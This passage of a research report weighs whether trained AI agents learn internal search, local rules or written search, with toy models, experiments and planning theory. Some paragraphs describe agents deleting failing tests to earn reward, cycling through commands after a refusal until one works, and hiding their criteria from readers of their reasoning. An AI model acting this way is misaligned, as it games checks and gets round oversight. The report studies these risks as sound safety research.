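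Barak and Edelman also infer from Swedish army test scores that raw cognitive skill matters less in jobs with long horizons. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and future doctors about 1.2, yet the executives earned three times as much. This is weak evidence, because a good executive also needs experience and abilities that the test didn't measure. Edelman, posting as benedelman, agreed that it might be the weakest point in the essay.

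Critics also objected more generally that some things about the distant future stay predictable despite chaos. Wealth and technology can accumulate for decades, so a planner can aim at them without predicting the details. Barak answered that simple rules capture most of what is predictable, while complicated rules are more sensitive to noise. That may often be true, but it's a conjecture about which patterns the world contains, and a better forecaster might find some that simple rules miss.

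Critics also argued that an agent may need to look only slightly further ahead than its rivals to win a war or a market. This is a good objection where there are rivals, but it doesn't apply to a payments library, which doesn't respond to the agent's plans.

One reader of the Alignment Forum copy of the essay *AI will change the world but won’t take it over* commented that building good heuristics and knowing when to use them are skills that improve with intelligence. The reader thought extra intelligence helps most with medium-term predictions, accepting that it helps little with very distant ones, where even the best possible forecast is poor, or with very near ones, where everyone does well.

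That middle range makes it harder to use the essay against the planner view. Barak and Edelman count winning a chess game and writing software to a specification as *short-term* goals, and use "long-term" to mean planning over years and among many people. Their argument is therefore compatible with a network searching intensively during a chess game or a week-long programming job. It does give a reason to doubt that companies will gain much from training agents to make ten-year plans. For tasks that take hours or days, the case for local rules has to rest instead on feedback that is frequent and easy to get.

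They also claim that if an agent is trained with a reward only at the end, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of getting a useful signal falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 10% chance per step, about 12% of 20-step attempts avoid every dead end, but only about 0.5% of 50-step attempts do. So training on final outcomes may teach an agent least on the tasks where lookahead would help most.

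Barak and Edelman add that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, benefited from being able to return to an earlier position and try something else, which real life doesn't allow. When they wrote, reinforcement learning had had little success outside games. Companies have since used it widely to train language-model agents. Those agents often work in software that developers can copy and reset, so the inability to go back is less of an obstacle. But if the agent can use the resets itself, it also has less need to look ahead.

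### The toy model with shared rules

The 2019 toy model favours search in varied environments because it assumes that rules tuned for one instance are useless in every other. Hubinger and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what counts as an instance. They give the example of an environment that always has the same large-scale features but random details. Programs that need repair are often like this, because each has its own details but many share languages, libraries and error messages.

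A small change to the formula can represent what they share. Suppose a share $\sigma$ of the tuning carries over to every instance, and training divides the rest among the $N$ instances as before. The best amount of search is then

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; (P - f(x))\left(\sigma + \frac{1-\sigma}{N}\right) + x.$$

This amendment is an illustration made for this report, not taken from Hubinger and colleagues. With $\sigma = 0$ it gives their original formula, and with $\sigma = 1$ all the tuning helps everywhere.

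If half of the tuning carries over, then with the earlier numbers, $P = 10{,}000$, $N = 100$ and $f(x) = x^2$, each bit of tuning gives every instance $0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505$ bits, compared with 0.01 before. Adding search is worthwhile until $0.505 \times 2x = 1$, so $x^*$ falls from 50 to about 1.

| Share that carries over ($\sigma$) | Bits from search ($x^*$), $N = 100$ | Search's share of the total | Limit of $x^*$ as $N$ grows |
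|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40% | 100 (the whole budget) |
| 0.01 | 25 | 12% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.4% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.02% | 1 |

Even a small overlap has a large effect. The last column shows that once some of the tuning carries over, more variety can increase the best amount of search only up to a limit. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the best amount of search would be hardly higher for a million different programs than for a hundred.

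The formula favors the local-rules view by assuming that training never runs out of shared rules to learn. Suppose instead that the instances share only 1,000 bits of rules, and everything else is specific to one instance. Once training has learned the shared rules, the original trade-off returns, and the best amount of search is again 50 bits. Search then supplies 50 of 1,115 bits per instance, or about 4%, though that small share could decide the outcome in the hardest cases.

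### What pretraining on human text changes

Pretraining on human text probably raises $\sigma$ a lot. Text contains the results of many searches that people have done, such as explanations of error messages, accounts of failed repairs and advice about what to try first. A network that has learned from this text starts agent training with rules that apply to programs it has never seen.

Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, while a future AI might train on a trillion. A person would need about 500,000 years to take in that many (Barak and Edelman write 5 million, but their own figures give the lower number). With that much training data, many situations that look new will resemble something in the data.

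This argument may be weaker if pretraining has already supplied most of the shared rules, because later training may then mainly improve how the agent handles instance-specific problems, where search helps. Later training can still teach widely useful habits, though, such as running the tests before declaring a job finished.

Pretraining might also make search easier to learn, since Hubinger and colleagues' point about predicting people applies to text that people wrote. If it made search four times easier to learn, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $N = 100$, the best amount of search would rise from about 1 bit to about 4. So if enough tuning carries over, making search easier to learn doesn't change the toy model's result much.

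### Search has to be fast, and training has to find it

Hubinger and colleagues themselves name two forces that work against learned search. One is pressure for fast computation. Training that penalizes slow networks favors storing good heuristics worked out in advance over redoing that work at every decision. They conjecture that neither the smallest logic circuit that solves a problem nor the one with the fewest layers can ever be a mesa-optimizer, though they call this speculative.

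This limit is especially strict for a language model, because each forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers. In the toy model, 50 bits of search means picking one candidate out of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. No network could check that many one at a time in a forward pass, so it would need a method that rules out large groups of candidates together. One bit of search only requires choosing between two candidates, which is far easier to do in a single pass. An agent can avoid the limit by spreading its work over many steps, but then much of the search may take place in text.

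The other force is the difficulty of reaching a search algorithm through training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network by small adjustments, so it is likely to reach search only if performance improves at almost every step along the way. A search algorithm needs parts that propose candidates, predict their results, score those results and use the scores to choose. If most of these parts have to be in place before any of them helps, training may never assemble them. A local rule is much easier to reach, because a slightly better response to one common error message immediately earns slightly more reward.

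This objection is weaker if the parts of search are useful separately. An agent with many long-horizon goals may need a world model anyway, and a network can use an estimate of how well things are going without comparing plans. Training might then only have to connect parts that already exist. Hubinger and colleagues also expect training to find search more easily in larger models, because they can represent more algorithms. Neither force rules out learned search, but both make local rules likely to be learned first, and replacing rules that already earn nearly all the reward would gain little.

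### When the rule is stored search

The main objection to the local-rules view is that it only moves the search, and the danger with it, from the network to the training process. If training produces a very good rule by trying thousands of edits and strengthening whatever led to passing tests, it has compared the consequences in advance and stored the results in the network's weights.

Local rules do move the search into training, but that changes the danger. Training ranks outcomes by the reward that developers chose, whereas a learned planner ranks them by its own criterion, which may be different. If the maze agent trained with red doors had only learned to turn towards red, it could still go to the wrong object when the doors were blue. But if a wall blocked its usual route, it couldn't work out a new one unless another learned rule happened to cover the case. Local rules work best in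 situations like those in training, which developers have had the best chance to check.

A serious safety worry remains even without internal search, because training also reinforces behavior that exploits mistakes in the reward. If deleting a failing test earned as much reward as fixing the program, the agent may have learned to delete tests, and it needs no planner or hidden goal to do so. Developers can penalize the deletions they notice, but the agent may still cheat in ways they didn't notice.

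An agent without internal search can also use trial and error to find new ways to cause harm. If it isn't allowed to read a file, for example, it might respond to each refusal with the next most likely command until one works, as it did with the payments library. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Barak and Edelman's essay made the related point that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning could make short plans in areas where it does have an advantage, such as breaking into computer networks.

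Trial and error is at least easier to monitor than internal search. A learned planner could reject 90 bad plans inside the network and act only on the one most likely to succeed. An agent that relies on feedback has to try its plans in the environment, where a log can record the failures and a person can intervene. This helps only if someone is watching and the first successful attempt does no permanent damage. It also helps less as the stored rules improve, because an agent that already knows the right command won't fail before it succeeds.

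## The view that search will be written out, not done inside the network

People who hold this view accept that some long tasks reward search, but they expect language-model agents to learn to search in text, in code or by trying things out. Training would then gain little from also building that search into a single forward pass.

### Where an agent can search

In the box puzzle, the agent can move in four directions and a solution takes 12 moves, so there are $4^{12}$, or about 17 million, sequences of that length. The agent could write, "If I leave this box in the doorway, the last box can't get through, so I'll move the other one first." It could write a short program to check all 17 million sequences, which takes a computer very little time. If it can reset the room, it could also play and start again whenever it gets stuck.

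The essay *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* separates that last method from the other two. Trying things on the real object needs few assumptions, whereas searching over a description fails if the description is wrong. But searching over a description is safer, because a dead end in written reasoning only wastes a few sentences, while one in the room can ruin the attempt.

Writing out steps also gets around the limit set by the fixed number of layers in a forward pass. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the input lists the links of two chains in scrambled order and names a starting point. The network has to say where the chain from that point ends. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, the paper proves that no transformer (the type of network behind language models) with a fixed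 number of layers can answer reliably in one step for every chain length. A single-layer transformer can do it if it writes out each link in turn.

Search, unlike following a chain, involves choices. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) study depth-first search, which follows one branch until it gets stuck and then returns to the last junction with an untried branch. They prove that a two-layer network can write each step correctly, because the text already records where the search has been. Extra layers let the network look ahead before it writes. With $k \ge 3$ layers, their construction looks $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, or 3 steps with four layers and 33 with eight.

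So a forward pass may be able to do quite a lot of lookahead, at least on a graph the network can read in full. The argument that search will be written out therefore has to depend on what networks actually learn in training.

### Planning without writing anything down

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested how many steps of planning a network can learn to do in one forward pass. Their task uses a *star graph*, which has a central node with several branches of equal length. The input lists the links in random order, with nodes labelled by random numbers, and then gives the centre and a target, which is the node at the end of one branch. The network must output the first node on the path from the centre to the target, without writing anything else first.

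Local cues don't help, because every branch has the same length and shape and every node next to the centre has two links. A network that picks one of those nodes at random will be right half the time with two branches and a tenth of the time with ten. To do better, it has to connect the target to the centre through all the links in between. Xu and colleagues left out branches of only two nodes, because in those the answer is linked directly to the target and the network can copy it.

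They trained each network on graphs of one fixed depth and scored only its final answer. They used ordinary supervised training because reinforcement learning usually lets a model write out intermediate steps. They counted a network as reaching a depth if it clearly beat guessing for at least one number of branches.

| Network | Training or prompting | Greatest depth reached |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
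| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 steps |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model, and the number before the "B" in a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters. A huge increase in size raised the limit only from three steps to five. Larger models handled many branches much better, though. With ten branches, the small transformer failed even at three steps, while Qwen2.5-7B solved those graphs perfectly.

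The small transformer was perfect at three steps with up to five branches, but no better than chance at four steps. Giving it 32 layers instead of 8, or making it wider, didn't help. Networks typically first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, although the small transformer never learned even that with ten branches. Networks that got past this stage either jumped to nearly perfect accuracy or memorised the training graphs and stayed at chance on new ones.

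The limits in the table are approximate. At five steps, Qwen3-32B solved graphs with four or five branches but failed with two, three or ten, so luck may affect whether training finds the strategy. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 100 graphs for each configuration, and they couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4. They treat the seven steps GPT-5.4 reached with written reasoning switched off as a lower bound. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and later models may do better.

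### Discovering a strategy and executing it

The most surprising result was that the best language models trained on five steps also beat chance on six, seven and eight, although models trained directly on those depths never did. So models could execute a strategy at depths where they couldn't learn it through direct training.

The reason is probably that training on five-step graphs alone doesn't reward partial progress. Suppose a network has learned to trace two links back from the target. In a three-step graph, this is enough to find the right answer. In a five-step graph, it takes the network only halfway along the correct branch. The network still can't identify which of the centre's neighbours to name, so it scores no better than before.

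Training on a range of depths removes this problem, because a network that can already search three steps needs to add only one more to solve four. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained a six-layer transformer on graphs that required up to 20 steps of lookahead, with each depth equally common. It solved nearly all of them, again in a single forward pass. When the training graphs stopped at 12 steps, it could also solve graphs that required 13 or 14, but nothing deeper. Ordinary random graphs worked much worse as training data. Most need only one or two steps of lookahead, and a network trained on them did poorly even at five.

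Xu and colleagues use this difference in training to explain why their networks did so much worse. That's plausible, but the two experiments differed in other ways too. The six-layer transformer was trained on 883 million examples, whereas Xu and colleagues' small transformer was trained repeatedly on the same 100,000.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) provide separate support in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They prove that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can tell whether two nodes are connected in any graph up to $3^L$ steps across. If most training graphs are within this limit, the model learns the general method. Training on graphs beyond the limit pushes it towards a heuristic based on how many links each node has. A network trained on problems that are too deep for it may therefore learn a local rule, even though only search would solve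 them.

The depth ceiling is therefore weaker support for the written-search view than it first seems. It shows that networks rarely discover deep internal planning when trained only on hard problems, but they could get much further if the training mix happens to include easier versions.

### What the written control shows

Xu and colleagues also trained the models to write out the path from the target back to the centre's neighbour before answering. All the language models then learned to solve 20-step graphs, the deepest tested, in about 20 training updates.

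This experiment both let the models write and gave them the correct text to imitate, one node at a time. It shows that a model can easily execute a long strategy in writing once someone has taught it the strategy, but not that the model would have discovered written planning if it had been trained only on a score for its answer.

The strategy also involves very little search, because only one path leads back from the target and the model just has to follow it. Saparov and colleagues tested written depth-first search, where a wrong branch is possible. Small transformers learned it more easily than search in one forward pass, but they still struggled as the graphs grew, and larger networks did no better. Those networks had no pretraining on human text, which may be why they had so much more trouble with this task than the language models had with tracing a path. Even so, the result is a reason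 not to assume that writing out a search always makes it easy.

### Does reinforcement learning produce written search?

Reinforcement learning on final answers is a better test of what models discover for themselves. The best-known case is R1-Zero, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format, but gave it no worked solutions to copy. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses became much longer. It increasingly checked its steps and explored alternative solutions, and it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark places where the model reconsiders something it has written.

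But *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the model DeepSeek built R1-Zero from already had this habit, writing things like "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero wrote them more often, but its answers weren't necessarily more accurate when it did.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, showed how much the results of reinforcement learning depend on the starting model. They used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$ makes 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Under identical reinforcement learning, a small Qwen model reached about 60% accuracy and a Llama model of similar size about 30%. Before this training, the Qwen model already checked its work and abandoned failing attempts, which the Llama model rarely did.

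Fine-tuning the Llama model on examples of this behaviour let it catch up. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well, as long as they showed the right kind of reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text of the same length didn't help. Written search therefore helped in this game, but reinforcement learning could strengthen it only in models that already did some of it.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of where such habits come from. It examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from models that almost never used the word "wait". Accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the word stayed nearly absent, and similar phrases such as "hold on" didn't replace it. By contrast, 13 of 14 models that started without the word began using it when developers fine-tuned them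 on written reasoning. In the open model OLMo-3, the word appeared during a late stage of pretraining, and reinforcement learning then more than doubled its frequency.

The study shows that reinforcement learning can raise accuracy a great deal without making a model visibly reconsider its reasoning, but the 17 runs don't establish that search moved inside the network. Some of the improvement may just be better formatting, since under the study's prompt one model scored only 10.8% before training. Many of the problems may also need no search, which would fit the local-rules view. A model can also compare options without using any of these words.

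Theory gives some reason to think that outcome rewards can teach written search under the right conditions. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, analyse a model that walks through a graph with $W$ long branches, only one of which ends at the target. Each branch has $K$ places where $L$ parallel links lead forward and a single link leads back. A model trained only on perfect solutions never sees a wrong branch, so it never learns to leave one. When it steps back, it keeps drifting forward again, and its expected time to reach the target grows like $WL^K$.

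A model trained by reinforcement learning still enters wrong branches, but it learns to backtrack directly out of them. Its expected time grows only like $WK$. With three branches, ten places in each and five parallel links, the two expressions give about 29 million and 30, respectively. Another model can then learn the same skill by imitating the successful model's written attempts.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that, in their chain task, a network rewarded only for the final answer learns to write out each link, but only if enough training examples start near the end of the chain. Without those easy cases, learning becomes infeasible as the chains get longer, so written reasoning also has a discovery problem.

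Pretraining probably gives written search its advantage. Human text contains many examples of people listing options, finding a mistake and trying something else, and a model can imitate them directly. No text shows the internal activations that would carry out the same search. Reinforcement learning can therefore start by strengthening written search, whereas internal search may first have to develop as a by-product of predicting text.

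### Is a written searcher a mesa-optimizer?

*Selection vs Control* quotes the 2019 definition of an optimizer, which requires both the search and the objective to be inside the system. Whether a language model that searches in text is an optimizer therefore depends on what counts as part of the system.

If the system is defined as the network during one forward pass, it does not search. Each pass could follow a local rule such as "write down another option", "note what goes wrong with it" or "choose the option with no problem noted". No single pass compares complete plans, and the search would stop if the text were removed. The objective may not be in the network either. If a user writes "get every test to pass", the model can copy this into its reasoning and judge each option against it, and a different instruction would make it search for something else.

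If the system is the network together with the text it writes, then written search is internal to the system. The network's weights determine which options are proposed, how they are evaluated and which one is chosen. The text only stores intermediate results, as paper does for a person doing long division. The weights may also apply a criterion that differs from the one in the instructions. If the agent that learned to seek red objects could plan in writing, it could work out a new route around a wall, and that ability is what made a learned planner more dangerous than a local rule.

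The second answer is better for judging what an agent might do, because a plan for reaching the wrong goal is just as effective if the agent wrote it down first. An agent that searches in writing isn't a learned planner in the strict sense, since the search doesn't happen inside the network, but it can have most of the abilities that make people worry about learned planners. If the written-search view is right, the main safety benefit is that people can read some of the search.

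How much of a written search people can read varies. An agent that searches by writing a program has to state its goal precisely, in the line of code that tests whether a solution is good enough. Ordinary written reasoning usually shows the options the agent considered, but may not show its criterion for choosing between them. A coding agent might write, "I could repair the refund function or delete the failing test. Deleting the test is simpler." A reader learns that the agent considered cheating, and can guess from many such choices what it cares about. But the preference for simplicity over working refunds came from the network's weights, and other options may also have been ruled out inside the network before the agent wrote anything.

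A model can stop writing out its judgments while still writing out its proposals. Early in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it reached the target, without saying what was wrong with the failures. Readers can easily follow this in Countdown because they can do the arithmetic themselves, but it would be much harder to follow in a business decision.

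Xu and colleagues argue that the depth ceiling makes it safer to rely on reading models' reasoning. If a model can't plan many steps ahead in one forward pass, it must write out longer plans, and they cite research suggesting that written reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. The argument is good for long, complicated schemes but much weaker for short ones. An agent needs perhaps two steps of reasoning to see that deleting a test will earn the reward, which is well within what even the small transformer managed.

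### What could move the search inside

Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers have good reasons to shorten it. A penalty for each word would seem to favour networks that do more in each forward pass, but it can also make written search more efficient. The second effect appears in Wei and Kim's analysis, where the reward includes a length penalty and the model writes less because it wastes fewer steps in wrong branches. Their model is too simple to have moved its search inside the network, though, since it chooses each step based only on the link it has just followed. A large language model under the same penalty might shorten its reasoning in either way.

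*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) tracks how often a model backtracks, checks its work or lists cases while training shortens its reasoning, and measures each behaviour as a share of all those identified. A fall in one share could mean that the model searches less, writes more briefly or now does part of the search internally. A better test for internal search would be to stop the model from writing anything and see whether it could now solve deeper problems than before.

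Developers could also deliberately train a network to do its written planning internally. Xu and colleagues tried this by teaching their small transformer to write the path back from the target, then removing nodes one at a time from the start of that text until only the answer was left. With two branches, the transformer reached six steps in a single forward pass, twice its earlier limit. With three, four or five branches, it still got no further than three steps. So the method can avoid the discovery problem, but this small network ran out of capacity.

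A bigger change would be to let models reason in *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that pass between a network's layers. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues at Apple, 2026) introduces a method called latent lookahead. At chosen points, the model feeds its hidden state back into itself several times before writing the next word. It is trained to predict the next several words of the correct answer from the resulting states. These states can influence one another in both directions, so the prediction of a later word can change the prediction of an earlier one.

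The paper's example is a small Sudoku puzzle in which the first empty cell could be a 1 or a 3. Looking ahead shows that a later cell has to be a 3, so the first must be a 1. On full-sized Sudoku puzzles, latent lookahead raised accuracy from 12.5% to 35.5%. Meaningless pause tokens, which give the model extra computation, did not improve accuracy on these puzzles, so the training to look ahead seems to have mattered. In mazes the gain was much smaller, from 18.5% to 21.5%.

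This is clearly lookahead, but it may not be search. Training rewards the hidden states for predicting one correct continuation, and nothing requires them to represent and compare several plans. However, Noci and colleagues find that a hidden state can represent a mixture of possibilities, which would be useful for search.

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, report something closer to a comparison of options. They studied a model with 3.5 billion parameters that passes its hidden state through the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. On 260 multiple-choice questions, the model typically first spread its probability across the options, then favoured one. In 32% of cases it later switched to another. The option it dropped was usually the wrong one that most resembled the question, and 52% of the switches ended at the correct answer.

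Cui and Ye call this search. The model does compare several candidate answers to a question, but it doesn't have to work out where a series of actions would lead. A switch from one answer to another might also just mean that a slower, more accurate judgment had replaced a quick one.

Reasoning of this kind can be partly readable. Developers trained this model to stop after any number of passes, so Cui and Ye could see its leading answer after each one. They could tell when that answer changed, but had no written reason for the change. Xu and colleagues note that developers of the most advanced models still mostly train them to predict text or to reason in writing. If that changed, the depth ceiling would be a much less useful guide to what a model can plan without writing it down.

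## When a long problem can be solved one step at a time

Training rewards search only if the task needs it, whether the agent searches in text or inside the network. The planner view and the local-rules view first differ on how often long tasks need search. Researchers in reinforcement learning and automated planning have studied this question in games and puzzles simple enough to analyse exactly.

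### A small trap

Suppose an agent starts in front of two doors. The left door gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The right door opens onto a corridor with six forks. The agent gets a reward of 10 if it takes the correct branch at every fork, and nothing if it makes any wrong turn. The best plan is to go right.

An agent that hasn't yet learned anything about the forks has to guess at each one, and it gets all six correct once in 64 attempts. Going right is then worth 10/64, or about 0.16, so an agent that picks the door with the higher value goes left, which is worth 1. Looking ahead helps because the agent can choose the best branch at some forks and guess only at the rest. Two steps of lookahead cover the door and the first fork, which raises the value of going right to 0.31. Three steps raise it to 0.63, and four raise it to 1.25, which is more than the left door is worth.

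If the agent's base policy instead takes the correct branch 90% of the time, going right is worth $10 \times 0.9^6$, or about 5.3, and the greedy choice is correct. The doors and forks are the same, but the agent needs one step of lookahead instead of four.

Suppose there are $n$ forks and the base policy chooses correctly at each with probability $p$. With $k$ steps of lookahead, going right is worth $10p^{\,n-k+1}$. The table gives the smallest $k$ for which this is more than 1, where $k=1$ is the plain greedy choice.

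| Forks | Base policy right 50% of the time | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 48 | 30 | 1 |
| 200 | 198 | 180 | 1 |

How much length matters depends on how reliable the agent already is. At 90% reliability, the greedy choice works for up to 21 forks, and at 99% it works for up to 229.

The example also depends on two features that many long tasks lack. If the agent could go back after a wrong turn, it would eventually reach the reward of 10 even by guessing. If the left door gave no reward, going right would be the greedy choice at any length, because a tiny chance of 10 is better than nothing.

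### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, turned this kind of calculation into a measure of how hard a task is to learn. They start from a very simple learning algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. It assumes that the environment is deterministic, so the same actions always have the same results. GORP chooses the actions for an episode one at a time:

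1. List every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions. If there are $A$ actions to choose from, there are $A^k$ sequences.
2. Try each sequence in $m$ episodes, acting at random after the sequence ends, and average the total reward.
3. Keep only the first action of the sequence with the highest average, then repeat from the next step.

If an episode has $T$ steps, GORP makes $T$ decisions. Each one takes $A^k m$ episodes of $T$ steps, so the total is $T^2A^k m$ steps, which is the same as $T^2A^{k+\log_A m}$. The *effective horizon* is the exponent at the cheapest setting that works:

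$$H = \min_k \,(k + \log_A m_k),$$

where $m_k$ is the smallest number of episodes per sequence with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. In the worst case, a learner may have to try about half of all $A^T$ action sequences, so a task is much easier than its length suggests when $H$ is far below $T$.

The second term is needed because a correct average doesn't help if the agent needs a huge number of episodes to estimate it. In the trap, four steps of lookahead give the right answer on average, but the 10 turns up in only one of eight tries. Trying each sequence of six actions once takes fewer total steps and finds the 10 exactly half the time, so $H = 6$ for this seven-step task. The definition also allows a different policy for the later steps. With the 90% base policy, GORP succeeds with $k=1$ and two episodes per action, so $H$ falls to 2 and the total number of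 steps falls from 3,136 to 196.

Laidlaw and colleagues use small examples to show what raises $H$. If only one sequence of actions earns any reward, $H$ is about as large as $T$. If every good action earns one point immediately, $H$ is small and hardly grows as the task gets longer. $H$ is just as small if the agent receives all those points in one sum at the end, because GORP runs every episode to the end and so counts them.

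This last result weakens the argument that delayed reward favours planners. An agent that receives a single score after 300 steps may not need lookahead if a good step still raises the expected final score when the agent carries on in its usual way. In a coding task scored by the number of tests that pass at the end, a correct repair will usually raise the expected score.

### Greedy choices in 155 games

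To see how often greedy choices work, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from a set of computer-generated video games and 33 small grid worlds. They used a program to list every reachable state in each one, up to tens of millions, so they could calculate the best actions exactly. Episodes lasted between 10 and 200 steps.

They then calculated the value of each action if the player acted at random afterward. In 104 of the 155 environments, about two-thirds, always choosing the action with the highest value was optimal. They also trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for five million steps per environment.

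| Greedy choice on random-play values | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments where the greedy choice was optimal and in 29% of the others. In the 15 environments where PPO succeeded although the greedy choice failed, adding a few steps of lookahead to the random-play values was also enough to succeed. The 24 failures in the top row may have occurred because the best action's value was too close to the others to distinguish in a reasonable number of episodes.

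The effective horizon takes that margin into account. Among the environments that PPO solved, training times predicted from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual times, compared with 0.24 for a worst-case formula based on the number of actions and steps. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The worst-case formula gives about $10^{25}$ steps of training for this game, but PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

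These results are good evidence that a task can be long without requiring deep lookahead, but weaker evidence about how common such tasks are outside games. Game designers usually award points often so that players can tell how they are doing. Laidlaw and colleagues also cut some games short to keep the number of states manageable, so a mistake that would only matter after the cut doesn't count against the greedy choice. They couldn't calculate effective horizons for full-length Atari games, but GORP beat both PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, in two of seven such games, and beat one of them in three more.

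A more serious problem is that an agent in a deterministic game can succeed by memorising one sequence of actions. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made the same 155 games unpredictable by adding a 25% chance at each step that the previous action would repeat. A fixed sequence no longer works in these versions. In more than half of them, choosing the action with the highest value under random play still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return, and a few steps of lookahead were enough in many others.

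They also built a learning algorithm, SQIRL, that explores at random and uses a neural network to estimate the values. It succeeded in 85% of the games where PPO and DQN both succeeded, and in none where both failed. So PPO and DQN probably succeed largely because shallow lookahead is enough in these games.

### Starting from something better than random

Language-model agents start from a pretrained policy rather than from random behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested PPO with this kind of start in 82 of the original environments, using policies that had learned from recorded human play or from a similar game. They recalculated the effective horizon with the pretrained policy filling in the later steps, and the new value predicted how much pretraining would change the training time. The 90% base policy in the corridor has the same effect. A language model that usually knows how to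 finish a repair can judge the first edit by what normally happens next, so a long coding task may have a much shorter effective horizon for it than for an agent that starts from random behaviour.

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) applies the greedy idea to language models that solve mathematics problems. Each step adds text, nothing in the environment is random, and the final answer is either right or wrong. The paper proves that, under these conditions, it is always optimal to take the step that would be most likely to lead to a right answer if every later step were chosen uniformly at random.

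An action's value is the chance that continuing at random after it would end in a correct answer. This chance is above zero exactly when a correct answer is still reachable, so an agent that always takes the highest-value action never makes a correct answer unreachable. The trap above is an exception only because the agent still gets a reward of 1 for falling into it.

But a value can be above zero yet far too small to measure. If a solution has 50 steps with ten options each, and only one path is correct, a random attempt succeeds with probability $10^{-50}$. The greedy choice would be optimal, but no learner could find it by random exploration. A good base policy helps by making success frequent enough to train on.

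### Planning puzzles and the distance to the goal

In classical planning, a program receives the rules of a puzzle and can calculate a score from them rather than learn one from experience. In *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, Hoffmann (2005) asked how far a program with such a score has to look ahead. He studied 30 families of puzzles, called *domains*, including all those used in the first four international planning competitions. Examples include Logistics, in which trucks and planes deliver packages, and the solitaire card game Freecell.

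The score comes from an easier version of each puzzle, in which actions never undo anything. A truck that drives from Leeds to York then counts as being in both cities and still has the fuel it burned. A state's score is the number of actions in the shortest plan that reaches the goal in this easier version. A planning program called FF approximates this score and uses it for *enforced hill-climbing*. FF searches outward from the current state until it finds a state with a lower score, moves there and repeats the search.

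Three things can go wrong. The program may enter a dead end that doesn't show in the score. It may reach a *local minimum*, where every way forward makes the score worse before it gets better. Or it may have to cross a flat stretch, where the score stays the same for many steps. Hoffmann proved, for the exact score, which of these can happen in each domain.

| What is true of the domain | Number of domains, out of 30 |
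|---|---|
| The score flags every dead end, or there are none | 24 |
| In addition, a fixed number of steps always leads out of a local minimum | 17 (13 have no local minima at all) |
| In addition, a fixed number of steps always leads off a flat stretch | 12 |

"Fixed" here means that the number doesn't grow with the size of the puzzle. Given the exact scores, enforced hill-climbing therefore takes polynomial time in the last 12 domains, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the puzzle's size. In Logistics, FF would never have to look more than two steps ahead, whether there were five packages or five thousand. The plan for five thousand packages takes many thousands of steps, so the task can get much longer without requiring deeper search at each decision.

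In Mystery, one of the domains that failed, trucks use fuel that can't be replaced. The easier world never uses up fuel, so the score can look fine even after a truck has burned what it needed for a later delivery. In an airport domain that also failed, two planes can block each other permanently, while in the easier world they pass through each other.

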